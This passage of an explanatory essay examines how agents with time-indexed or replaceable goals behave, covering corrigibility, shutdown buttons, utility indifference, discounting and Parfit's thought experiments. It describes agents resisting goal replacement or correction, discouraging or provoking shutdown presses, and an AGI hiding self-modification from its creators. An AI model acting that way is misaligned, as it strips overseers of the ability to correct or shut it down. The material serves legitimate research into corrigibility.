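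These results concern agents that change themselves, whereas in the cups puzzle and the ten-day world the change comes from outside the agent. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers a case closer to those two, in which an agent gathers rocks and a user can affect its reward function. If the agent accounts for this possible change, its best policy is to avoid the user and keep gathering rocks.

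We can apply the different ways of valuing a plan to the ten-day world, where the agent can again use a day to block the replacement. Heinisch's post adds an agent that judges everything by the utility function it will have at the end.

| Agent | How it judges the ten days | What it does | Diamonds | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Each day by the function in force that day | Builds the factory by day 5, lets the replacement happen | 4 | 15 |
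| Ignorant | All days by u₁, without foreseeing the change | Makes diamonds, then builds on day 6 | 5 | 12 |
| Realistic | All days by u₁, foreseeing the change | Blocks the replacement | 9 | 0 |
| Judging in hindsight | All days by u₂ | Builds on day 1 | 0 | 27 |

The intended answer to the cups puzzle is the hedonistic rule, under which the agent serves the goal it will have when the results arrive. As long as the replacement goal is fixed, the rule gives sensible behaviour, and the hedonistic agent makes the same things as the time-indexed agent with k = 1. But if the agent can choose its next goal, under the same rule it should choose the easiest one. Suppose it can, without giving anything up, adopt a utility function that gives 3 points a day whatever the agent does. It then expects 30 points instead of 19 and no longer has any reason to make anything.

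The author also argues that the cup-lover faces a dilemma. If it ignores the coming change, it isn't really intelligent, and if it takes the change into account, it isn't really pursuing its terminal goal. The realistic agent avoids the dilemma because it takes the change into account by preventing it, which serves its current goal. Intelligence helps an agent foresee that it will want paperclips but doesn't make it value them in advance, so the puzzle doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis.

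### Two utility functions in one program

A designer could specify that an agent should use u₁ in some cases and u₂ in others. A common objection in alignment research is that this isn't reflectively stable, because while the agent uses u₁, it has an incentive to edit its own code so that it will always use u₁.

The objection holds for the agent whose goal will be replaced. On day 3 it uses u₁ to judge everything, including what it will make on day 8. It would rather make a diamond on day 8 than a paperclip, so it has an incentive to remove the line of code that brings in u₂. If it removes the line, it makes nine diamonds instead of five.

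The objection fails for an agent with a time-indexed goal. Its program can also contain both functions and a date, but on day 3 the agent already judges day 8 by the number of paperclips made on day 8. If it deleted the part that refers to paperclips, its later self would make diamonds that are worth nothing by the function it uses now. Two agents can therefore follow the same schedule of diamonds and paperclips even though only one has a reason to tamper with it. To tell them apart, one has to check how each agent evaluates the days after the switch before the switch happens.

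The time-indexed agent also differs from the hedonistic one, although both score day 8 by paperclips when everything goes to plan. The hedonistic agent scores day 8 by whatever utility function it has that day, so it can change the standard by changing itself. The date sets the time-indexed agent's standard, so editing its code would change what it makes but not how much those things are worth by that standard.

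Hibbard's paper contains a design with a switch of this kind. Until step M, the agent acts on a training utility function that motivates it to learn about its environment. It then switches to a mature utility function defined in terms of what it has learned. If the agent planned its whole future by the training function alone, it would have a reason to put off step M for ever. But utility in Hibbard's framework depends on the history, and the length of the history shows which step the agent has reached. A designer can therefore write "training function before M, mature function from M on" as a single function, and the proof that the agent won't modify itself then also covers the switch.

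*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) examines an agent whose reward function has two parts, one that applies before someone presses a button and one that applies afterwards. The agent has an incentive to protect its reward function from material changes. Even while it acts on the first part, it has an incentive to protect the second, which it may never use, as long as there is any chance that someone will press the button.

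Combining both utility functions into one removes the agent's incentive to rewrite its goal, but not its incentive to control the event that triggers the switch. As with the clock and the freezing river, the agent may have a reason to press the button itself or to stop others from pressing it.

Reflective stability isn't always desirable, either. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist if its designers try to correct a mistake in its original utility function. If a realistic agent is supposed to learn its values by changing its utility function over time, it will have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. The designers could avoid this conflict by building the learning into one fixed utility function, as they could with a switch date, but then they have to know in advance what the agent should learn from.

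### The Russian nobleman

An agent that can't prevent its goal from changing may try to limit what its later self can do. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) suggests this for an AI system that is unable or unwilling to make its preferences consistent. People also limit what their later selves can do, and philosophers have asked whether they are entitled to.

The best-known case comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to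 exist, and of the man who asks as a corrupted later self. In middle age he does ask her to let him revoke the document.

By the young man's values, the document makes sense for the same reason that blocking the replacement makes sense for the ten-day agent. His case is milder in that he only restricts what the older man can do with the land, whereas the agent prevents any paperclip-lover from ever existing.

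Parfit asks whether the husband can now release his wife from her promise. Most people think that the person we made a promise to can always waive it, provided that nothing clouds his judgement. Parfit compares this to a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to disregard any later contrary order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. A smoker who asks friends to refuse him cigarettes is different, because addiction clouds his judgement when he begs for one. The middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. So if his wife believes he can't release her, she must believe that in some sense he isn't the man she made the promise to, and that her commitment is like a promise to someone who has died.

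This fits Parfit's view that a person's identity over time consists in psychological connections, such as memories and lasting intentions, which can be stronger or weaker. When these connections become weak enough, we can speak of a later self. Similarly, the forum commenter split the cup agent into two, and Schwarz advised an agent to treat its later selves like other agents.

But if the older man is another person for the purposes of the promise, he has claims of his own. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that Parfit uses half of a principle, that only the self who received a promise can waive it, and forgets the other half, that one self can't commit another. The young man is giving away land that his later self will inherit. Beck says that on Parfit's account he is entitled to give away only what his current self would inherit, so the question of revoking the document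 would never come up. Parfit himself notes that one might object to a promise that begins "I, and all of my later selves" on the grounds that nobody can bind more than his present self.

Beck thinks the wife's position is no simpler. If some twenty years have turned her husband into a new self, they may have done the same to her, and then she isn't bound by what her younger self promised. Even her marriage becomes doubtful, because her vows were to last until her husband's death, and Parfit likens the loss of the young man's ideals to a death. In a less drastic version, Beck treats the changes as partial. The husband has lost his socialism but has kept many of his memories, character traits and projects, and his wife made her promise to the whole man, not only to his socialist side. She therefore keeps some of her obligation, and he keeps some of his right to release her from it. Beck doesn't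 claim to know which of the two weighs more.

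## Paperclips wanted on some days and unwanted on others

The diamond-then-paperclip agent ignores diamonds once they stop counting, but a utility function can also make the same object valuable on one day and harmful on the next. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised such a case in a LessWrong discussion. He wanted an agent that maximises paperclips on Monday, minimises them on Tuesday, and maximises them again from Wednesday on. A designer would need to write this as a utility function without giving the agent a reason to switch itself off for Tuesday.

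A commenter answered with a calendar. Add up the paperclips that exist on each day, but put a minus sign in front of Tuesday's:

U(h) = p(Mon) − p(Tue) + p(Wed) + p(Thu) + p(Fri) + p(Sat) + p(Sun)

Here p is the number of paperclips on a given day, and the sum stops after one week to keep the numbers small. (Parfit's better-known example about Tuesdays asks something else, whether a person can reasonably not mind pain on that day.)

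### A week with a minus sign

Suppose the agent starts the week with 100 paperclips. It can melt them on Monday night and make new ones from the metal, which takes some time.

| Plan | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri to Sun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 100 | −100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 500 |
| Melt them, new ones by Wednesday | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 600 |
| Melt them, new ones by Thursday | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 300 | 500 |
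| Melt them, new ones by Friday | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 400 |

The agent melts its paperclips if it can replace them by Wednesday, is indifferent if replacement takes until Thursday, and keeps them if it takes until Friday. In the last case, each of the 100 paperclips lowers the agent's utility by one point on Tuesday, but melting them would forgo two points each later in the week. Knowing only that the agent dislikes paperclips on Tuesdays is therefore not enough to predict whether it will melt them.

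Switching itself off doesn't help the agent, because Tuesday's paperclips lower its score whether or not it is running. In Armstrong's version of the puzzle, the agent can neither make nor destroy paperclips during the first week and needs that time to build infrastructure. The minus sign on Tuesday's paperclips then doesn't change its behavior, and it builds on Tuesday just as it did on Monday. On Tuesday it still wants paperclips from Wednesday on, so it has no reason to wreck Monday's work. Armstrong worried that the Monday agent would shut down to prevent such damage, which would make sense if its goal were going to be replaced on Tuesday rather than following a calendar throughout.

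The commenter then moved the minus sign to every day from Thursday on, and let the agent make and destroy paperclips from the start. Keeping 100 paperclips all week would now score 300 − 400 = −100, and melting them at midnight on Wednesday would score 300. So the agent makes its paperclips out of something with a low melting point and has a furnace ready. It may also build machines to hunt down other people's paperclips, but it won't let the machines destroy any before Thursday.

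### A chance event that flips the sign

Armstrong's own design has no calendar. Let u be the number of paperclips at the end, and let X be a random event that the agent can't influence. At some future time X will turn out to be 1, with a small probability ε, or 0. The agent maximises

u# = (2/ε)Xu − u

If ε is 0.01, then 2/ε is 200. A paperclip is worth 200 − 1 = 199 points if X is 1, and −1 point if X is 0. For any fixed number of paperclips, the expected utility is:

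- before the event, 0.01 × 199u + 0.99 × (−u) = u
- after the agent learns that X = 0, −u
- after the agent learns that X = 1, 199u

The agent therefore makes paperclips before the event because they are so valuable in one case out of 100. In the other 99 cases, it destroys them afterwards. If the valuable case occurs, it keeps making them, since multiplying every score by 199 doesn't change how it ranks its options.

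As Armstrong points out, though, the agent isn't quite an ordinary paperclip maximiser before the event. It will give up some paperclips to stay flexible. Given a choice between 100 paperclips that nobody can destroy and 90 that it can destroy whenever it likes, it takes the 90. The permanent ones have an expected score of 100. It would destroy the other 90 if X were 0, scoring 0, and keep them if X were 1, scoring 17,910, so their expected score is 0.01 × 17,910 = 179.1. It would even take 51 destructible paperclips over the 100, since their expected score is about 101.5. The calculation that reduced u# to u relied on the final number of paperclips not depending on X, which is no longer true when the agent can destroy them.

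Armstrong's remedy is to multiply the first term by a large number Ω. With Ω = 100, a permanent paperclip has an expected value of 199 points and a destroyable one 199.99, so the agent won't give up even one paperclip in a hundred for flexibility. But the agent also becomes harder to convince that X is 0. Under the original formula, it turns against paperclips once its probability for X = 1 falls from 1% to below 0.5%. With Ω = 100, that probability has to fall below 0.005%, so the event must leave little room for doubt.

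In both designs, one fixed utility function produces opposite behaviour at different times. The agent that follows the calendar knows on Monday what it will do on Tuesday, while the agent that depends on a chance event knows only what it will do for each outcome. Both agents are time-consistent and, like the diamond-then-paperclip agent, have no reason to edit their goals beforehand.

### Events the agent can influence

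If the agent could influence X after all, it would put great effort into making X equal 1, since 100 permanent paperclips would then score 19,900 instead of −100. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls an event unriggable if its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows.

Their example of a riggable event involves a robot at a concert. Its job is to give wristbands to adults at the door and later sell drinks at the bar to anyone wearing one. A human checks its wristband decisions 1% of the time, and it loses a point if the check finds a mistake. It gains a point for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband. Giving a wristband to a visitor who looks too young loses it less than a hundredth of a point on average and makes a one-point sale almost certain, so it gives everyone a wristband.

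A button that people press to change an agent's goal is also riggable. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) study a button that should make an agent shut down in *Corrigibility*. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. The obvious design scores the agent by its normal utility function if nobody presses the button, and gives it a score c for shutting down if somebody does.

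Suppose an agent will make 100 paperclips if left running, and the chance of a press is 50%. At a cost of 10 paperclips, it can discourage a press, which lowers the chance to 10%, or encourage one, which raises it to 90%. Its expected scores are:

| Score c for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Discourage a press | Encourage a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 83 | 27 |
| 100 | 100 | 91 | 99 |
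| 300 | 200 | 111 | 279 |

If c, the reward for shutting down, is too low, the agent discourages people from pressing the shutdown button. If c is too high, the agent encourages them to press it, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might do so by behaving badly enough to alarm its programmers. It does neither when shutting down is worth as much as carrying on, but no fixed c can guarantee that. For example, if c is 100 points and the agent later finds enough wire for 1,000 paperclips, c will be too low.

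### Paying an agent to change its goal

Utility indifference is a family of methods that adjust an agent's utility as circumstances change. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI system with explosives attached, in case it turned against people. The system would normally try to take control of the detonator. His proposal rescales the utility of the worlds in which a chosen event happens, so that on average they are worth the same as the worlds in which it doesn't. If the chosen event is one that would set off the explosives, the system has no reason to prevent it.

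*Proper value learning through indifference* applies the idea to changes of goal and illustrates it with charitable donations. Suppose someone gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks money given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. If you give £9 to the malaria charity on her behalf, she can switch her £10 to Oxfam and lose nothing by her own values. Similarly, Gandhi should accept a pill that would make him a murderer if he is fully compensated for the difference it would make, as judged by his present values.

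A designer can pay an agent directly in utility. When its goal changes from u to v, it starts to maximise

v + E(u | the goal stays u) − E(v | the goal changes to v)

The first expectation compensates the agent for what it would have achieved, as measured by u. The second cancels whatever it expects to gain, as measured by v. The post's first attempt mistakenly measured the second term with u instead of v. With that error, if v is u minus 10, the change doesn't affect what the agent does but lowers its score by 10 points, so the agent would resist it.

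In the ten-day world, suppose the goal changes after day 5 from u₁, which counts diamonds, to u₂, which counts paperclips. If the agent makes diamonds through day 5, it has 5 diamonds when the goal changes. It would have had 10 by the end under its old goal, and will now make 12 paperclips. Its compensatory reward is the number of diamonds it would have had minus the number of paperclips it will make, or 10 − 12 = −2, so its total is 12 − 2 = 10. If it instead builds a paperclip factory on day 5, it will make 15 paperclips but would have had only 9 diamonds, so the compensatory reward is 9 − 15 = −6 and the total is 15 − 6 = 9. If it spends a day blocking the change, it makes 9 diamonds and also scores 9.

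So the agent makes 5 diamonds and 12 paperclips, and doesn't interfere with the change. It doesn't prepare to make paperclips, unlike the time-indexed agent when k is 1, or defend its diamonds, unlike the ten-day agent when it foresaw its replacement. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes such an agent as a pure maximiser of u before the transition and of v after it.

An agent that plans as if its goal won't change can do worse by that goal. Suppose the agent can make 3 diamonds on day 5, or wait for better tools and make 5 on day 8, but can't do both. It waits, because waiting would produce more diamonds if its goal stayed the same. On day 8 it no longer wants diamonds, so it makes none.

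### Can a utility function depend on the time step?

*Double indifference is better indifference* gives the agent a "meta-utility" that equals u up to time t, and v plus a correction term after t. A commenter asks how a utility function can depend on the time step when it assigns numbers to histories of the world, and guesses that the formula adds up rewards from u before t and from v afterwards, plus the correction.

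The objection is right about utility functions over histories. Such a function can assign different values to Monday's and Tuesday's paperclips, but it can't assign the same history one value on Monday and another on Tuesday. Read literally, the formula therefore describes one goal being replaced by another.

*Indifference utility functions* turns them into one:

- U(h) = v(h) + C if, in history h, someone presses the button and the change goes through
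- U(h) = u(h) otherwise

C is the correction term, E(u | press, change fails) − E(v | press, change succeeds). The change must have a small chance of failing, because otherwise the first expectation would condition on an impossible event. The formula now assigns each history a single number without referring to the present moment. It also differs from the commenter's guess, because u and v each evaluate the whole history instead of dividing it at t.

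C is unusual in a utility function because it depends on what someone expects as well as on what happens. If the designer fixes C for each history in advance, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies as usual. If the agent calculates C from its own estimates when the change comes, it can gain by distorting those estimates beforehand, so that it seems to be giving up a lot of u and getting little v. *Double indifference* notes that the agent can't distort them too far, because it will need the same estimates for planning, and proposes a second layer of compensation to remove the incentive.

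### What indifference fails to secure

Soares and colleagues tested a version of the method with no random chance of failure, in which the agent acts as if the button will not be pressed until it is. They found that this agent may arrange for the button to be pressed when events go badly. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Just watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. But if the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent values this plan at 10.

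Armstrong's version avoids the problem if the agent can't influence whether the change fails. But the agent still acts as if the change will never go through. A participant in the *Double indifference* discussion notes that it will bet at any odds that it will never come to maximise v.

Indifference also gives the agent no reason to preserve the arrangement. Soares and colleagues prove that if it writes software for heavy machinery, it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machinery obey the shutdown button. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent would expect neither to gain nor to lose by deleting its own compensatory reward. Unlike a goal that changes by calendar date, the arrangement is therefore not reflectively stable. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest making the reward cancel slightly less than all of the expected v, so that the agent would lose a little by deleting it.

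Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that shuts down on command, neither prevents nor causes the command, builds only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements in every environment of a certain kind, if the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards and gives future rewards some weight.

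*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) removes that weight. Its agent cares only about its immediate reward, which is a prediction of how well its action would serve the original goal if it refused all changes to that goal. The agent can refuse changes without losing reward, so it has no reason to sacrifice reward to prevent them. Accepting earns the same predicted reward plus a small bonus, so it accepts. This worked in simple grid worlds where standard training produced agents that avoided shutdown. However, the agent is still indifferent between not interfering with changes and preventing them in a way that loses no reward, so Hudson advises designing the channel for changes so that disrupting it reduces reward at least slightly.

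## Goals weighted by distance from the present

A time-indexed goal attaches its weights to dates, while a now-relative goal attaches them to delays. Economists call the second practice discounting. The agent multiplies the utility of each future event by a weight that depends on how long it has to wait, then adds up the results. The rule that gives the weight for each delay is the discount function, and two kinds matter here:

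- Exponential: the weight for a delay of t days is δᵗ, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. The weight falls by the same fraction every day.
- Hyperbolic: in the simplest version, the weight is 1/(1 + t). It halves over the first day of delay, but falls by only about 1% between a delay of 100 days and one of 101.

### How a preference reverses

Suppose an agent with the weights 1/(1 + t) can choose between 100 paperclips on day 10 and 150 on day 12, and doesn't have to decide until day 10.

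| Day | Value of 100 on day 10 | Value of 150 on day 12 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100/11 = 9.1 | 150/13 = 11.5 | Wait for 150 |
| 5 | 100/6 = 16.7 | 150/8 = 18.8 | Wait for 150 |
| 7 | 100/4 = 25 | 150/6 = 25 | Indifferent |
| 8 | 100/3 = 33.3 | 150/5 = 30 | Take 100 |
| 10 | 100/1 = 100 | 150/3 = 50 | Take 100 |

The agent learns nothing between day 0 and day 10, and the options stay the same. An exponential agent would compare 100 with 150δ² on each of these days, because any further delay shrinks both values by the same factor. It plans to wait, and does wait, if δ is above about 0.82.

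A trader can profit from the reversal. If the hyperbolic agent starts with a claim to the 100 paperclips, it will give the trader one paperclip on day 0 to swap that claim for a claim to the 150, and another on day 10 to swap back. It then has its original claim and two fewer paperclips. This does not meet Gustafsson's strict standard for a money pump, because an agent that foresaw the second swap would refuse the first.

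Weights fixed to calendar dates never produce a preference reversal, however uneven they are. If a paperclip counts 0.3 on day 10, 5 on day 11 and 0.25 on day 12, then 100 paperclips on day 10 are worth 30 and 150 on day 12 are worth 37.5, whether the agent calculates this on day 0 or on day 10.

### Strotz's consumer

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a consumer who has a fixed stock to use up over some period. At the moment τ, the consumer values a plan at

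Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) × u(C(t), t) dt

where C(t) is consumption at date t, u is the utility of that consumption, and λ is the discount function. Time enters the formula twice, since λ depends on the delay t − τ and u can depend on the date t itself. Strotz illustrates the difference with champagne on 26 September. He might give it a certain weight because the day is a certain distance away, or because it is his birthday. Only in the first case does the weight change as the day approaches.

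The best plan spreads consumption so that a little more would add the same weighted utility at every date. When the consumer reconsiders later, λ is measured from the new present, while u is unchanged. In general, the old plan remains best only if this shift multiplies all the remaining weights by the same constant, which requires λ to be exponential. As Strotz puts it, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 must be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

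This result restricts only λ, though economists often cite it as showing that only exponential discounting is consistent. Strotz lets u depend on the date in any way, provided that it doesn't also depend on the moment of evaluation. The goal "diamonds until T, then paperclips" is expressed entirely in u, with λ equal to 1 throughout.

Strotz also asked how a consumer with inconsistent preferences might behave. We can compare the possibilities by giving the hyperbolic agent two more options on day 0. The first is to put its wire into a slow machine that will deliver 120 paperclips on day 11, which is worth 120/12 = 10 and rules out the other two deliveries. The second is to give up one paperclip to make its choice of the 150 irrevocable.

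- If it follows each new preference as it comes, it turns down the machine because it plans to wait for the 150. On day 10 it takes the 100. Strotz calls people who do this spendthrifts.
- If it plans around its later selves, it knows that it will never wait until day 12. Its real choice is between 9.1 and 10, so it starts the machine and gets 120. Strotz calls this consistent planning.
- If it binds its later selves, it pays the paperclip and gets 150. On day 0 this is worth 11.5 − 1 = 10.5, which beats the machine. Strotz calls this precommitment. He had his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest.

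Strotz thinks that people whose discounting is still inconsistent would always prefer to precommit if the future were certain. In practice they precommit less often, because they don't know what they will want or what opportunities will arise, and they will give something up to keep their options open. Someone whose discounting has become exponential has no reason to precommit, even under certainty.

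### The exact condition for consistency

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, allow the weights to change with the agent's age in any way at all. At each time step the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1. At time k (which here is a time, not an exchange rate) it judges the future by a list of weights **d**ᵏ, in which dᵏₜ is the weight it gives to the reward at time t. Weights lie between 0 and 1, and at least one weight for time k or later must be positive. The lists for all times together form a discount matrix **d**. It is time-consistent if and only if, in every environment and after every history, the lists from any two times up to the present recommend the same action. Their theorem states that the following are equivalent:

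1. **d** is time-consistent.
2. For each k there exists a real number αₖ such that dᵏₜ = αₖd¹ₜ for all t ≥ k.

In other words, the agent may rescale all its remaining weights together as it ages, but may not change their ratios.

Multiplying every remaining weight by αₖ keeps the agent time-consistent, because it multiplies the value of every plan by αₖ and so leaves their ranking unchanged. (αₖ must be positive, because no weight can be negative and at least one remaining weight must be positive.) The converse can be shown with an environment that offers a single choice between a reward r₁ at time t₁ and a reward r₂ at time t₂, set so that the agent is indifferent by its weights at time 1. If the ratio of the two weights is different at time k, the agent is no longer indifferent then. A slight change to one reward would make it prefer one option at time 1 and the other at time k. A time-consistent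 agent must therefore keep the same ratio for every pair of remaining dates, so all the remaining weights change by the same factor αₖ.

The hyperbolic agent fails this test because the ratio of its weight for day 10 to its weight for day 12 rises from 13/11 on day 0 to 3 on day 10. Strotz's result also follows, because when the weights depend only on the delay, the ratios can stay constant only if each extra day of delay reduces the weight by the same fraction.

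To check the goal of diamonds and then paperclips, we have to combine the two goods into one stream of rewards, because weights for diamonds alone would be 1 on days 1 to 5 and 0 afterwards, and the definition forbids having no positive weight ahead on day 6. Let each day's reward be the number of diamonds made if the day comes before T, and the number of paperclips made otherwise. (Dividing by 3 keeps the factory's output within the permitted range.) On every day of the ten-day run, the agent gives weight 1 to each remaining day up to day 10 and weight 0 to anything later. So αₖ = 1 for every k from 1 to 10, and the condition holds. Lattimore and Hutter list this pattern, which they call fixed lifetime discounting, among their consistent examples.

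A goal that will be replaced doesn't fit the theorem in this way, because the reward itself would depend on when the agent evaluates it. The reward for day 8 would be the number of diamonds on that day if the agent evaluated it on day 3, but the number of paperclips on that day if the agent evaluated it on day 8.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) makes the condition part of its definition of a time-consistent discount sequence, which is one fixed series of non-negative weights with a finite sum. The agent divides its return by a normalising factor that has the same role as αₖ.

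### Nearly consistent weights

Lattimore and Hutter illustrate the harm inconsistency can do with an agent that cares equally about the present step and the next one, and not at all about anything later. The agent can take a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on, but can collect only once. At every step, the next step offers a larger reward, so the agent puts off collecting forever and gets nothing.

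An agent that knows it is inconsistent can do better by treating the problem as a game with one player per time step. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under mild assumptions, such a game has at least one plan from which no player gains by changing its own part alone. This example has two such plans, collecting at odd steps and collecting at even steps, and they lead to different rewards. Lattimore and Hutter see the lack of a unique answer as another reason to choose consistent weights.

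Small inconsistencies do less damage. To measure it, they use the agent's regret, which is the value it loses, by its weights at time 1, because it follows its changing preferences instead of its original plan. Let D(k, j) be the sum of the absolute differences between the weights at times k and j, over the dates that are still to come at both times. Let t be the time by which the original plan has at most ε left to earn. Then

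regret ≤ ε + D(1, t) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(t − 1, t)

If the weights change by a total of 0.001 at each step and nothing after step 100 matters, the regret is below 0.2, on a scale where a full reward at full weight is worth 1. Rounding errors in a consistent set of weights are therefore mostly harmless. But the bound grows with the number of steps, and Lattimore and Hutter construct cases where the regret nearly reaches it, so small changes can add up over a long run.

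### Rewriting the weights

An agent that can edit its own program has another way to bind its later selves. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that gives weight 1/(1 + t) to utility t periods away. They suggest that it could change this weight to

1/(1 + t + m)

where m is the number of periods since the change. If the paperclip agent does this on day 0, then on day 10 it values the 100 paperclips at 100/(1 + 0 + 10) = 9.1 and the 150 at 150/(1 + 2 + 10) = 11.5, as it did at the start, and it waits. As t shrinks, m grows by the same amount, so each date keeps the weight it had on the day of the change. The agent has turned its now-relative goal into a time-indexed one.

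The agent's reason for the rewrite is the usual one for preserving a goal, since it uses its present weights to rank what its later self might do. The effect depends on when the agent rewrites itself. By day 8 it prefers the 100 paperclips, and a rewrite on that day would make this preference permanent.

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an AGI might not make the change, at least at first. Its creators may have blocked it from editing its goals, or it may dislike being edited. It may find it easier to bind its later self in other ways, such as by making that self less intelligent or corrupting its information. It may want to hide the ability from its creators until they no longer control it, or it may have something more urgent to do. Finally, the new weights depend on elapsed time, which relativity makes pass more slowly for a fast-moving traveller, so a copy of the AGI that returned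 from another solar system could disagree with the original about the same choice.

They also claim that a utility function that emerges unpredictably will "almost certainly" be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. That doesn't follow, because the number of inconsistent discount functions doesn't show how likely one of them is to emerge, and a utility function need not weight events by their delay.

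### Exponential discounting from temporal neutrality

Paul Samuelson proposed exponential discounting in 1937 for simplicity, and did not claim that people ought to discount this way. Strotz's result later led people to treat it as a rational standard. According to *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, the usual argument for this standard has a gap. Suppose someone would take $100 now over $120 in a week, but would wait the extra week for the $120 if both sums were a year away. She has stated both preferences on the same day, so she hasn't reversed either one. If she still wants to wait when the year is over, nobody can exploit her.

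The paper fills the gap with two principles, both of them versions of the idea that the timing of a good should not matter in itself:

1. It should make no difference whether an event is past, present or future. This implies time-consistency.
2. It should make no difference where an event falls on the calendar. This implies time-invariance, so moving the outcomes and the moment of choice by the same amount doesn't change the ranking.

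The agent's preferences are also stationary, because Halevy showed that any two of his three properties imply the third. Together with the usual axioms of expected utility, stationarity implies an exponential discount function. The argument doesn't determine the discount rate, which may be zero, in which case the agent doesn't discount at all.

A time-indexed goal satisfies the first principle but violates the second. The paper concedes that time-invariance "isn't remotely plausible" at face value, because people care about the dates of birthdays and meetings and expect to die. It considers it hopeless to defend time-invariance by separating pure preferences about dates from preferences about what happens on them. It favours including the date in the description of the good, so that birthday champagne and ordinary champagne are different goods with different utilities.

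If we treat a January paperclip and a December paperclip as different goods in this way, the agent that wants diamonds and then paperclips no longer conflicts with the derivation. It is an exponential discounter with a rate of zero, so we can't use the derivation to show that it is incoherent. We can still ask whether it is reasonable to favour some dates over others.

### Discounting in language models

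*Utility Engineering* (2025) measured how language models weigh money now against money later. Models chose between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times as much after a delay of 1 to 60 months. The paper estimated the later sum each model valued as much as $1,000 now, and fitted curves to the results. A hyperbolic curve matched GPT-4o's choices closely, but an exponential curve did not. The hyperbolic fit improved with model scale, though the main analysis excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

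This pattern would produce reversals if the weights moved with the present. But the questions varied only the delay, and a model with fixed weights for calendar dates could give the same answers. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a more direct test, which checks whether a model takes the smaller reward when it is immediate but the larger one when both are far away. This also tests stationarity. To detect a reversal, an experimenter would have to keep both reward dates fixed and ask again when the first one arrived.

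*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* notes that anyone who can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially at that rate. A model's choices between earlier and later payments may therefore reflect its beliefs about interest rather than the weight it gives to later events.

Measurements of how steeply language models discount the future also disagree. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model discounted more steeply than humans do, over delays from 1 month to 50 years. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire and found that models discounted less steeply than humans, with hyperbolic discount rates below 0.005 against about 0.013. Asking the models to reason step by step made a smaller one less patient and a larger one more patient. In *Sparks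 of Rationality* (2026), most models did not show the expected steady relationship between the delay, the size of the reward and the willingness to wait.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested models with deadlines, which are closer to time-indexed goals because a deadline gives zero weight to everything after it. Models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model at the centre of the study, still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choices depended on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only frontier models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family chose correctly in at least 95% of cases. The smaller Claude models reached 95% by using a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines.

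## A person indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays

The agent that wants diamonds until a set date and paperclips afterwards satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and keeps to its plans. It could still be unreasonable to let a date matter so much. Philosophers have mostly debated this using an imaginary case from *Reasons and Persons*. A man cares a great deal about his future pleasure and pain, and he cares equally about every future day except Tuesdays. He never cares about pleasure or pain on a future Tuesday, though once the day comes he cares about what happens to him as anyone would. Given a choice between a very painful operation next Tuesday and a much less painful one next Wednesday, he chooses the one on Tuesday.

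Parfit stipulates that the man knows the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one it will hurt, and that Tuesday is just a name in a conventional calendar. The man isn't doing penance or trying to toughen himself, either of which might justify accepting the worse pain. He can defend his choice only by saying that the agony will be on a Tuesday, which Parfit says "is no reason."

### Arbitrary lines

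Parfit does not consider odd likes and dislikes irrational. Some people love cold showers and others hate them, and many can't bear the squeak of chalk but don't mind very similar squeaks. He thinks preferences about which pains and pleasures to have are more open to criticism, and he compares the Tuesday man with two others.

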